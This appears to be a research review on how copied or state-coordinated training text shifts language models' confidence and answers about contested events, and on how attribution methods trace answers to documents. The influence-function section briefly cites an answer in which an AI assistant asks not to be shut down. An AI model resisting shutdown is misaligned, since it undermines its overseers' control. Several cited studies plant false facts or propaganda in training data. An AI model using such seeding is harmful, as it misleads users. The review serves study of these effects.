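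For wrong answers about films and songs, confidence rose with this count in every model. The correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.66 after the researchers adjusted for how well known the subject and the answer each were. So a model that names the wrong director is more confident if that person and the film often appear together, as they might if that person produced the film. The correlation was no weaker in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 than in the 7-billion-parameter version. For basketball players, the correlations were near zero (−0.10 to 0.04), probably because few articles mention both a player and a given city.

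Ni and colleagues also argue that models' wrong answers tend to be more popular than the right ones, but their figures are mixed. When GPT-3.5 named the wrong director, the median popularity score was 5 for its answers and 21 for the correct ones. For songs and basketball, the wrong answers were more popular.

Popularity counts can also help correct a model's confidence. When the team adjusted each model's confidence with them, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and expected calibration error fell from 0.356 to 0.050. This worked because right answers usually had even stronger links to the question than wrong ones. It would fail on a subject where one side had copied a false claim often enough to make its link the strongest.

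Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, gave 22 open models multiple-choice questions and measured each option's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. The models' average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 however popular the chosen option was, but their accuracy fell from 0.45 for the least popular choices to 0.03 for the most popular.

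Most of that fall comes from the design of the test. In several versions, the researchers deliberately made the wrong options more popular than the right one, so a popular choice was nearly always wrong. A better comparison is between randomly chosen wrong options and the most popular ones. Accuracy barely changed for Llama 3 8B, from 44.9 to 45.5 per cent, but it fell for the commercial models, for instance from 65.1 to 58.7 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Popular wrong answers therefore mislead some models, but the effect is much smaller than in the headline figures.

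Confidence rises more steadily with frequency for single tokens. *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined LLaDA, a model that fills in missing tokens instead of writing from left to right. Its average confidence was 0.68 for tokens that occur 10 to 100 times in a small training set and 0.88 for those that occur more than 100,000 times. But words like "the" are easy to predict from grammar alone, so this is weak evidence about the model's confidence in claims.

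Questions about common misconceptions are closer to the Ostrel example because the often-repeated answer is wrong. Tian and colleagues included TruthfulQA, a set of 817 such questions, in their tests of stated confidence. GPT-4's expected calibration error was 0.024 on trivia and 0.350 on TruthfulQA, while Claude 2's was 0.072 and 0.345. We would expect this pattern from models calibrated to text. But TruthfulQA's designers picked questions they expected to be hard, and nobody counted how often each misconception appeared in the training data.

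### Confidence in disputed claims

All of these studies use general knowledge. None measures how confidence changes with the number of copies of a political text, and no other study from 2025 or 2026 appears to do so. The closest substitute is Churina and colleagues' training on false facts, in which the share of ambiguous answers hardly changed as the number of false passages increased.

Even studies of political statements often don't measure a model's confidence that the statements are true. *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2026), for example, scores lines such as "Iran now and Russia are now against us" on whether a fact-checker should look at them.

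When a question has no agreed answer, researchers can measure how often a model hedges rather than how accurate it is. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) describes a task in which an AI auditor looks for subjects on which a model presents contested claims as settled. The auditor writes ordinary questions, such as what caused the collapse of Bronze Age societies, and counts the answers that contain no hedging. It flags a subject if the share of unhedged answers is significantly above 33 per cent, on the assumption that a well-calibrated model would hedge on contested topics at least 67 per cent of the time.

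That threshold is a convention, since some contested questions deserve more doubt than others. The test also can't detect excessive hedging, so a model that called the forty documented deaths in Ostrel an allegation would pass easily. Propaganda may aim to create such doubt, because a government that can't get its denial accepted may be content if readers see the hospital records as one side's story.

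Comparisons between languages need a baseline too. According to *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), GPT-4o gave confidently worded wrong answers to general-knowledge questions 18 per cent of the time in Mandarin and 11 per cent of the time in English. If a model sounds more certain about Chinese politics in Chinese than in English, researchers should first check how much of the difference also appears on non-political questions, such as ones about chemistry.

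### Why measures of confidence disagree

If a developer turned the model from the Ostrel example into an assistant, its confidence that Tolvia fired first could look quite different depending on how a researcher measured it.

| Measure | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Probability of "Tolvia" before post-training | 0.81 |
| Share of 50 sampled answers after post-training | 50 out of 50, or 1.0 |
| Confidence the assistant states when asked | "About 60 per cent, because accounts differ" |

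The first number reflects the copies. The second can be higher because reinforcement learning encourages a model to put its probability on the answers people prefer, as Tian and colleagues explain. If raters prefer a clear answer, the model may give the more likely one every time.

*Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that a model that is 70 per cent confident of an answer will be right most often if it always gives that answer, rather than giving it 70 per cent of the time. The paper argues that output probabilities and stated confidence describe different distributions, so researchers shouldn't expect them to match. On this view, a model's samples may agree more after post-training partly because the model has a better way of choosing answers, although their agreement is then a less useful measure of doubt.

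A model's stated confidence depends on how it has learned to talk about confidence. Post-training can change this independently of ability. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites several studies in which training on human feedback altered stated confidence even when it improved performance. The form of the question also matters. On science questions, Tian and colleagues reduced the calibration error of GPT-3.5's stated confidence from 0.234 to 0.065 by having it list four possible answers with a probability for each. Listing alternatives might also help when repeated text gives a one-sided account, if the model has learned any other account.

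Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, searched the training data for the source of models' stated confidence. For each question, they retrieved ten training documents that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a confidence score. They then estimated how strongly each document had influenced the model's stated confidence. Documents about the subject had the greater influence 0.78 times as often as documents about confidence in OLMo2-13B, and 1.42 times as often in the smaller OLMo2-7B.

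If these estimates are right, some models' stated confidence depends more on how people write about certainty than on what the training data contains about the subject. Extra copies of a claim might then raise the probability of the answer without changing the stated confidence much. The estimates are rough because the search relied on shared words and nobody retrained a model without the documents.

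On SimpleQA, Wu and colleagues found that stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, while agreement among repeated samples did much better. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) found that token probabilities and agreement were each partly informative. Combining them roughly halved GPT-4o-mini's calibration error on one fact-checking benchmark, from 39.4 percentage points for stated confidence to 20.8.

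Wu and colleagues got better-calibrated confidence estimates by putting a neutral sentence before each question and checking whether the answers changed. For example, a question about a singer's 2019 record might follow a remark that artists can release records in any year. Calibration error on SimpleQA was 0.166 with this method, compared with 0.393 for ordinary repeated sampling. The method exposes guesses, but a model might repeat a falsehood learned from hundreds of copies whatever the context, and the method would then score that falsehood as credible.

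### Repetition inside a prompt

Psychologists have known since 1977 that people rate a statement as more true if they have seen it before. Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, tested whether this illusory truth effect also occurs in GPT-3. They wrote 100 statements, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches". In the first round, 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants rated some of these statements on qualities such as interest. In the second, both groups rated a mixture of old and new statements.

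Earlier exposure to a statement raised its truth rating on a six-point scale by 0.26 points for people and 0.54 for GPT-3, for statements near the middle of the scale. It didn't significantly raise ratings of interest, importance or sentiment. The effect on truth ratings disappeared for both people and GPT-3 when the first task had been to judge whether the statement was true.

Newer models don't all behave this way. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) had four models play a social media user. Each model read five feeds of four posts, with one statement appearing in every feed, and then rated that statement and three new ones on a seven-point scale. The researchers collected 336,000 ratings. If repetition raised every kind of rating, they attributed the increase to general familiarity rather than an effect on perceived truth.

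| Model | Change in truth rating | Change in importance rating | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | Largest effect on truth |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | General effect of familiarity |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | Small effect on truth only |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 | No effect on truth |

The surrounding posts mattered more than the repetition. Differences between feeds accounted for about 25 per cent of the variation in ratings, while the choice of model, the type of rating and the repetition together accounted for 6.4 per cent.

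These experiments put the repeated text in a prompt, which doesn't change a model's weights, so they don't measure the effect of repeated training text. Griffin and colleagues considered fine-tuning GPT-3 on the statements instead, but decided that this would be more like testing people on facts they had learned at school. The amount of repetition is also unrealistic for training, since the repeated statement made up a quarter of the posts in the simulated feeds, a share that no campaign could reach in a web crawl.

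The results are more relevant to retrieval, where a chatbot may read several copies of one report before it answers. But both experiments only compared statements the model had seen with statements it hadn't, so they can't show whether additional copies of a report in the search results have any effect beyond that of the first.

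## Tracing an answer back to the text behind it

Most of the experiments so far began with a chosen text and measured what a model learned from it. Explaining a particular answer requires working backwards to the few documents, among billions, that may have caused it. Researchers call this data attribution.

*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three grounds for linking an answer to a document: the answer resembles it, the document changed the model's behaviour, or a developer merely used the document. Only a change in behaviour makes the document a cause. Suppose a model says Tolvia fired first at Ostrel. If the Marenian agency's report caused that answer, the same model trained without the report and its copies would have answered differently.

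A researcher can look for wording that the answer shares with the report, test whether the model can finish the report's sentences, estimate the report's effect from the model's gradients, or retrain the model with the report removed or added. Each method gives stronger evidence than the one before it.

### Shared wording

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the first system that compares a model's answers with its full training data within seconds. For one version of OLMo 2, that data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data. The system finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the data, keeps the most unusual ones (about 23 for a typical answer) and retrieves up to ten documents for each.

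If more than ten documents contain a stretch of text, the software picks ten at random. A user who traced a sentence about the liberation of Ostrel would see ten documents whether the training set held eleven copies or 500. A researcher could count every occurrence with a separate query to the underlying index.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause, and *DataDignity* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own ranking of source documents. An answer can also depend on text that it doesn't copy. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, rebuilt OLMoTrace's method as a faster open-source tool and used it on three base models, including Olmo 3 32B. The longest stretch that a model's continuation shared with the training data averaged 13 to 18 tokens when the prompt was an ordinary sentence, and 25 to 32 when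 it was the opening of a training document. A match of 13 tokens is about ten words, often too short to identify one news report as the source.

Small edits to a text make it harder to match to its source. In tests on computer code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables broke long matches into fragments that many documents share, so OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first. Templated announcements could cause the same problem. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) offers a search that tolerates replaced, added and missing words, so it could find edited reprints, but not translations.

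Waight and colleagues used phrase completion to test for Chinese state text, and DFRLab used it to test for an RT article. Phrase completion is better evidence that a model learned from a text, because the model has to supply the words itself. But a model can recite a text and still fail to use it when answering a question, as happened with the invented biographies in Hubble.

### The influence formula

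Influence functions estimate how an answer would change if a developer added or removed one training document, without training the model again. The idea comes from statistics in the 1970s. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. For a document *z* and an answer *a*, the influence is

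$$\mathcal{I}(z,a) = -\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(a)^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$$

Here *θ* stands for the model's weights. The first term is the gradient of the answer's loss, a list showing how a slight increase in each weight would change that loss. The last term is the same list for the document's loss. The middle term is the inverse of the curvature matrix *H*, which describes how steeply the loss on the whole training set rises as the weights move away from their trained values. The inverse reduces the effect of weight changes that would make the model much worse at predicting its other training text.

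Adding one copy of *z* to *N* training documents changes the answer's loss by about *I*/*N*, and removing one changes it by about −*I*/*N*. For example, if a model has a single weight, the answer's gradient is −2, the document's is −3 and the curvature is 4, then the influence *I* is −(−2 × ¼ × −3), or −1.5. With 1,000 documents, another copy would lower the answer's loss by about 0.0015, making the answer slightly more probable.

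A real model has billions of weights, and *H* has a row and a column for each, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse and colleagues also searched only part of the training data and left out the effects of post-training. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with language models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. One reason is that a change in the weights doesn't always correspond to a change in behaviour.

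Different attribution methods also pick out different documents. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. Rankings of the training documents agreed little between methods that use gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding models or shared words. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) adds another method, which adjusts the model slightly towards and away from an answer and measures which training documents become easier or harder to predict. Because methods can disagree, a claim that one article had the most influence on an answer needs support from more than one kind of method.

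### Influential pages that don't state the fact

The documents that most influence a factual answer often don't state the fact. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4 and used a gradient method called TrackStar to score all 365 million passages for influence on each of 5,415 facts. To check the scores, they gave the finished model one more training step on a highly ranked passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

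| Method for ranking passages | Facts with a passage that states them in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| TrackStar (gradients) | 51.5% | 2.11 points |
| BM25 (shared words) | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko (similar meaning) | 82.6% | 0.54 points |

Ordinary text search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but training on TrackStar's passages had more than twice the effect. For the statement that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, TrackStar's top passage listed a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For a question about someone's native language, the top passage gave the person's birthplace as Amsterdam, from which a model could guess Dutch. Other influential passages mentioned only the answer, and training on them may make a model more likely to give that answer to any question of that type.

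A page that influenced the answer about Ostrel might therefore be an old article about Tolvian border raids. The agency's report may also have affected the answer, even if it isn't among the top-ranked documents.

As models grow, the sources of an answer become harder to recognize by shared words but easier to recognize when the answer is a fact. Grosse and colleagues traced an answer in which an AI assistant asks not to be shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared only words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer. In the 52-billion-parameter model, they shared its theme, and the top one was a scene from a novel about the computer Hal. Chang and colleagues found that the passages influencing a factual answer were more likely to state the fact as models grew and trained for longer.

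Word order also affects the scores. Grosse and colleagues found almost no influence from passages where the words of the answer came before those of the question. If that pattern holds, "Tolvian forces fired first at Ostrel" might score near zero for the question "Who fired first at Ostrel?", although it answers the question directly.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence scores by removing training sentences that contained a grammatical pattern or a fact. They checked that a model trained without those sentences had not learned the pattern or fact, then examined whether the sentences scored highly for the model trained on the full text. The high-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact.

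One of their measures would suit political framing. It takes a document's influence on the correct sentence and subtracts its influence on an almost identical incorrect one. Applied to "liberated" and "captured", it could separate pages that favour one verb from pages that are merely about Ostrel.

### How copies hide one another

Removing one of many copies changes almost nothing, so every copy can have a low score even if the copies together determine the answer. Suppose 500 pages reprint the agency's report and blame Tolvia, while 100 independent pages blame Marenia. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives "Tolvia" a probability of 500/600, or 83.3 per cent. The last column multiplies the effect of removing one copy by the number removed.

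| Copies removed | Probability of "Tolvia" | Actual fall | Fall predicted from single copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3% | 0.03 points | 0.03 points |
| 250 | 71.4% | 11.9 points | 7.0 points |
| 400 | 50.0% | 33.3 points | 11.1 points |
| 500 | 0% | 83.3 points | 13.9 points |

The individual effects of the 500 copies add up to only a sixth of their combined effect. Removing one of the independent pages would raise the probability of "Tolvia" by 0.14 points, five times the effect of removing a copy. A ranking by size of effect would therefore place all 100 pages that contradict the answer above the 500 copies that produced it.

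Adding copies produces the opposite error, an overestimate. If the training set held only the 100 independent pages, the first reprint would raise "Tolvia" from zero to about 1 per cent. Multiplying that by 500 gives an impossible 495 points. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) describe both errors in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* and correct for them by adding a term for each pair of documents that measures how similarly the two affect the answer. In tests on small models, their estimates were closer than simple sums to the results of retraining without a group of documents.

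Adding up the estimated influence of individual training examples may help to compare groups of them. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) found that these sums correlated strongly with the actual effects of removing each group from training, although the predicted sizes could be far wrong. The paper's theory indicates that the correlation won't hold for every dataset.

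Repetition also weakens the gradients themselves. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a Qwen model invented facts, using between 1 and 50 differently worded documents for each, and measured what share of those documents each method could find. On one task, going from 1 document to 50 cut the share from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for a method called TRAK, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for the method that Grosse and colleagues had used. Yu and colleagues trace part of the problem to the standard training loss, whose gradient for each token is

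$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = (1-p)\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{odds}}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives the token, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{odds}}$ is an alternative loss whose gradient lacks the factor 1 − *p*. This factor halves the gradient when *p* is 0.5 and reduces it to one hundredth when *p* is 0.99, so the better a model has learned a sentence, the less influence the formula assigns to the documents that contain it. Using the alternative loss and counting only each document's highest-scoring tokens raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

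Searching by shared words worked well throughout this experiment, partly because each invented function had a unique name. It would have more trouble telling apart two sides' reports on a battle, because both use the same place names.

Scores from a finished model can also miss what happened early in training. Eichin and colleagues found that by step 10,000 of about 143,000, a Pythia model already predicted more than 80 per cent of the tokens in passages it would go on to memorize. They scored saved versions of the model from different points in training, which can show when a passage had its effect.

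For copied political text, it makes sense to group the copies before estimating their combined effect. The estimate depends on which texts the group includes. If the training set also held 50 paraphrases of the agency's report, removing only the 500 reprints would lower the probability of "Tolvia" from 85 to 33 per cent. A researcher who overlooked the paraphrases might conclude that the remaining 33 per cent had nothing to do with the agency.

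### Training with and without the text

Retraining a model without a group of documents is the most direct test of whether they caused an answer, but it also takes the most compute. Chang and colleagues considered it infeasible for full-scale pretraining and used their single extra training step instead. Sindlinger and colleagues retrained only GPT-2-sized models, on at most 5.6 billion tokens.

Training the same model twice can produce different answers by chance, so a 0.03-point effect from a single copy would be impossible to detect. Removing the whole group of copies gives a clearer result, provided the researcher repeats the training several times and compares the results with those from removing a similar number of other pages.

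Sindlinger and colleagues summarize two 2026 studies, by Nadkarni and colleagues and by Cohen and colleagues, in which removing or anonymizing the names in a fact made models less likely to learn it. But Nadkarni and colleagues also found that pages naming both halves of a fact, such as a person and a birthplace, don't fully explain how models learn it. Models can sometimes give the right answer without any such page by choosing a common answer or drawing on related facts. Likewise, if other articles usually describe Tolvia as the aggressor, a model might keep blaming Tolvia even after every report on Ostrel is removed.

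Adding documents takes much less computation than removing them, because a researcher can continue training an existing model. Waight and colleagues added scripted Chinese news, and Tian and Rizoiu added Facebook posts about arson. Such experiments show that a text can produce an answer, but only removing a text already in the training data can show that it was responsible for one.

### Partisan text in open training sets

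Research on domestic politics has mostly compared the balance of views in training data with the views that models express. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled English documents from the training data of three open models. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, which included non-political pages.

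| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio of left to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, second stage | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Olmo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | Olmo 3, preference pairs | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

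Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six datasets. The ratio was highest in the post-training data, which contained less political text overall. The classifier's instructions defined left and right by the positions of the main American parties, so the ratios might differ under another country's definitions.

Classification errors could move the ratios in either direction. On news articles labelled by people, the classifier found 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones and 75 per cent of the right-leaning ones. Because it missed more of the left-leaning articles, the true imbalance may be larger. But the reported accuracy figures imply that it wrongly labelled about 8 per cent of the other articles as left-leaning and about 5 per cent as right-leaning. Both rates are higher than the shares of political text in most of the datasets in the table. Ordinary web pages should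 be easier to classify than news, but the team's test on web documents included no neutral pages, so how often the classifier labels such pages as political is unknown.

The researchers then compared the datasets with the models' responses on eight policy issues, such as migration, welfare and the environment, using 239 statements from European voting advice websites. The average correlation was 0.88. For Pythia it was 0.66, which was not statistically significant.

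Each correlation uses only eight data points, one per issue. The pretraining datasets are also so similar (average correlation 0.96) that a model's views would probably match a dataset it never trained on almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues stress that the results are associations and don't show that changing the data would change the models. They counted documents without grouping copies, so the results don't show whether repetition contributes to the imbalance.

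Ceron and colleagues also describe two narrower studies. In *From Data to Model in Bias* (WSDM 2026), You, Lee and colleagues used keywords on specific topics to search C4 for political content. Xu and colleagues (2025) examined training documents related to 32 US Supreme Court cases and found a strong correlation between the views in those documents and the models' views. Such searches can reveal patterns only on the subjects researchers choose.

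Experiments that change the training text give better evidence of cause. Ceron and colleagues cite several studies that made models slightly less left-leaning, including an early experiment of this kind by Feng, Park and colleagues (2023).

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) uses a more closely matched comparison. The researchers took 52,304 political articles found in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, and trained copies of the same models on one version or the other. The training settings were identical, so any difference between the copies should come mainly from how the two encyclopedias treat the same subjects. A similar experiment could compare two governments' reports on the same battles.

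### Contested events and fully open models

No published study appears to have traced a model's answer about a contested event to a group of copied documents, partly because most companies that release a model's weights keep its training data private. Outsiders can test whether a Llama model reproduces an RT article, but they can't count the copies it trained on or remove them.

Fully open models make this tracing possible because their developers also publish the training data. Barmina and colleagues needed 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time and 52 terabytes of storage to index Olmo 3's pretraining data. With such an index, a researcher could find which reprints of a report survived deduplication, check whether they were added in pretraining or later, and list the pages that contradict them.

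Repeating all of Olmo 3's pretraining would be too expensive for most research groups. The second stage used less than 2 per cent as many tokens as the first, so a group could start from a saved version of the model and run only that stage, once with the copies and once without. That would measure the effect of copies added late in training, which is probably larger than if the same copies were spread over the whole run. The result would apply to Olmo 3 and not necessarily to ChatGPT or Claude, though OpenAI and Anthropic could run the same test on their own data.

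## Whether the shift reaches facts about contested events or only tone

Much of the evidence on state-coordinated text, including the comparison of 37 countries, measures favourability, so it can't show whether users get the facts wrong.

Some disputed questions, such as how many people an airstrike killed or which army holds a town, have a checkable answer. Questions of legal status, such as whether an annexation was valid, depend on which laws and votes a person accepts. Two sides can also agree on every date and number but disagree about how to describe an event, such as whether a town was "liberated" or "captured".

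Tests of factual knowledge can fail to distinguish control of a territory from its legal status. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of models from how many facts they recall, takes its answers from the database Wikidata. Wikidata lists Cape Plaka, in Crimea, under Ukraine, so a model that answered "Russia" would be marked wrong even though Russia governs the cape. The benchmark's developers dropped one such question, about an islet in the South China Sea, and in other cases kept Wikidata's answer.

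### Death tolls in two languages

The most direct test of a checkable fact concerns casualties. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 how many people died in 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinian targets and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurdish targets. They put each question 50 times in the attacker's language (Hebrew or Turkish) and 50 times in the language of the group under attack (Arabic or Kurdish). They then averaged the relative gap over the *N* strikes for which both languages produced a number:

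$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{t_i - a_i}{\tfrac{1}{2}(t_i + a_i)}$$

Here *a* is the mean estimate in the attacker's language and *t* the mean in the other language. The gap was 34 per cent for Hebrew and Arabic and 33 per cent for Turkish and Kurdish, with uncertainties of 11 and 12 points. The formula divides by the average of the two estimates, so a gap of 34 per cent could mean 8.3 deaths in Hebrew and 11.7 in Arabic, which puts the Hebrew figure 29 per cent below the Arabic one.

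GPT-3.5 was also more likely to deny a strike or describe a different event when answering in the attacker's language. It did so 50 times in Hebrew compared with 7 in Arabic, and 52 times in Turkish compared with none in Kurdish. Many Turkish answers described 13 dead Turkish soldiers in a cave. They seem to refer to captives whom the Kurdish militant group PKK killed in 2021. Turkish media covered the killings heavily.

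To check whether the model had learned biased reporting, the researchers looked up Arabic news coverage of the Israeli strikes. The death tolls in those reports matched an independent conflict database, but GPT-3.5's estimates were significantly higher in both languages. When the model gave a number in Hebrew, it was on average lower than in Arabic, which favors the attacker, but also closer to the record.

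Steinert and Kazenwadel suggest that GPT-3.5 couldn't match a minor strike to its own death toll, so it gave a number from a deadlier, better-known attack or a running total for the whole conflict. If they are right, repeated text can produce a false answer even when every copy is accurate, because the model applies a much-reported number to the wrong event. They didn't test this by changing the training data.

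When the researchers asked what had happened in each strike, the model's descriptions also differed by language. Its Arabic answers mentioned killed children six times as often as its Hebrew answers did. The Hebrew answers used "terrorist" over six times as often as the Arabic ones. Both details could be true of the same strike, so the answers differ in emphasis but not necessarily in accuracy.

A smaller test of GPT-4, using ten strikes from each conflict, found gaps in the same direction, but GPT-4 gave exact numbers less often. Both models are old by late 2026, and no study appears to have repeated the test on current ones.

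### Which country a territory belongs to

The retrieval experiment described earlier used BORDERLINES, a set of questions about 251 disputed territories that was originally built to test what models answer from memory. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) built it from a Wikipedia list in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, with 726 questions in 49 languages. Each question asks whether a place is a territory of one claimant or another. For 161 of the territories, the list gives a single country in control.

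They compared GPT-4's answers with Wikipedia's under several instructions. The last column gives the bias, calculated as in the retrieval experiment: the relative difference between the two columns before it.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Agreement in the controlling country's language | Agreement in other claimants' languages | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most likely country | 76.9% | 63.2% | 21.6% |
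| Answer as a UN peacekeeper | 74.6% | 67.7% | 10.2% |
| Answer as a citizen of the country whose language is in use | 80.6% | 60.3% | 33.8% |

The language of the question changed which country GPT-4 named in a substantial minority of cases. This is stronger evidence of a factual shift than a difference in tone would be, because users would get different answers. But "a territory of" can mean that a country governs a place or that it has a legal right to it. A model could have learned both facts and still use a different meaning in each language.

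GPT-4's main answer about which country Crimea belongs to changed with the language of the question, which suggests that the shift reached facts and not only tone. When asked in Russian, it named Russia but added that other countries recognize Crimea as Ukrainian. When asked in Ukrainian, it named Ukraine and added that the annexation was illegal.

Told to answer as a peacekeeper, GPT-4 named Ukraine in both languages. But the same instruction made its answers about the Golan Heights, which Israel took from Syria, differ by language. GPT-4 named Israel in both Hebrew and Arabic by default, but as a peacekeeper it named Syria in Arabic.

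### Crimea in state media and in current models

The Russian and Ukrainian articles in WorldStateMedia agree on much of what happened in Crimea. Li and colleagues extracted statements from both sides about the incident of 25 November 2018, when Russian ships stopped three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait. The table gives examples from the English articles.

| Matter in dispute | Russian state media | Ukrainian state media |
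|---|---|---|
| Number of sailors held | Over 20 | 24 |
| Right of passage | The vessels illegally crossed Russia's maritime border | The vessels were travelling between two Ukrainian ports |
| What Russia did | It arrested the vessels and restrained the sailors | It fired on the vessels, seized them and captured the sailors |

The accounts give compatible numbers but differ over whose waters these were and how to describe the arrests. The Russian examples don't mention the shooting. A model trained mostly on the Russian account could get the date, the ships and the number of sailors right but leave out that Russia opened fire.

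The two sides also emphasize different subjects. When each side wrote in its own language, Russian outlets supplied 64.6 per cent of the statements about the 2014 referendum on joining Russia, including its official result of 96.77 per cent in favour. Ukrainian outlets supplied 68.1 per cent of those about the Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars, which Russia has banned as extremist. When Li and colleagues had a program choose yes-or-no questions to tell the two sides' English articles apart, the question it chose most often was whether the article described Crimea as part of Russia. Crimea's legal status seems to distinguish the two accounts better than any single event.

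In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models "Who owns Crimea?" in three English wordings. Eight, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek, usually named Ukraine, while the small model Mistral 7B named Russia. In the study's disputes between countries with different languages, the models tended to support the side whose language the question was in.

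The broadest study of newer models, Chupilkin's *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026), covers the whole war. Chupilkin had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with 20 statements in 112 languages, ten times each. The statements form ten pairs, each with one pro-Russian and one pro-Ukrainian argument. Two pairs concern Crimea. In one of them, the pro-Russian statement bases a legitimate claim to the peninsula on Russia's historical ties, and the pro-Ukrainian statement bases it on Ukraine's recognized borders.

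Chupilkin calculated the balance as average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, so it runs from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (fully pro-Russian).

| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin Chinese (simplified) | −42.7 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by 25.5 points less in Russian than in Ukrainian. Leaving out any one pair of statements barely changed the ranking of countries, so neither Crimea pair alone explains the pattern.

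Chupilkin gave each country the average score of its official languages and compared these averages with public opinion and government policy. Countries with less pro-Ukrainian scores tended to view Russia more favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and to support Ukraine less often in UN votes (0.38 across 183). Among 41 donors, those with more pro-Ukrainian scores gave more aid relative to the size of their economies (−0.71).

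Russian state text alone can't easily explain these results, because answers in Russian were not the most favourable to Russia. Poor comprehension may explain some of the scores nearest zero. A model that couldn't understand a language would rate both sides' arguments about equally, and there is very little Sango text online. Poor comprehension is a weaker explanation for the link with aid, since most of the donors are wealthy countries whose languages are common on the web.

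The 20 statements concern motives, justification and the terms of a fair peace, which no official record or map could settle. The study therefore shows that current models' judgements vary with language, but it does not show that their factual claims do. No study appears to have asked current models in both Russian and Ukrainian who governs Crimea and, separately, whose territory it is under international law.

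### Taiwan in two scripts

Comparing Chinese scripts comes closer to isolating the influence of text. Taiwan uses traditional characters and mainland China uses simplified ones, but software can convert a sentence from one script to the other without changing its words. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) used this conversion to test four open models. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and so belongs to one side of the dispute, but comparing the models' results in the two scripts doesn't require deciding which side is right.

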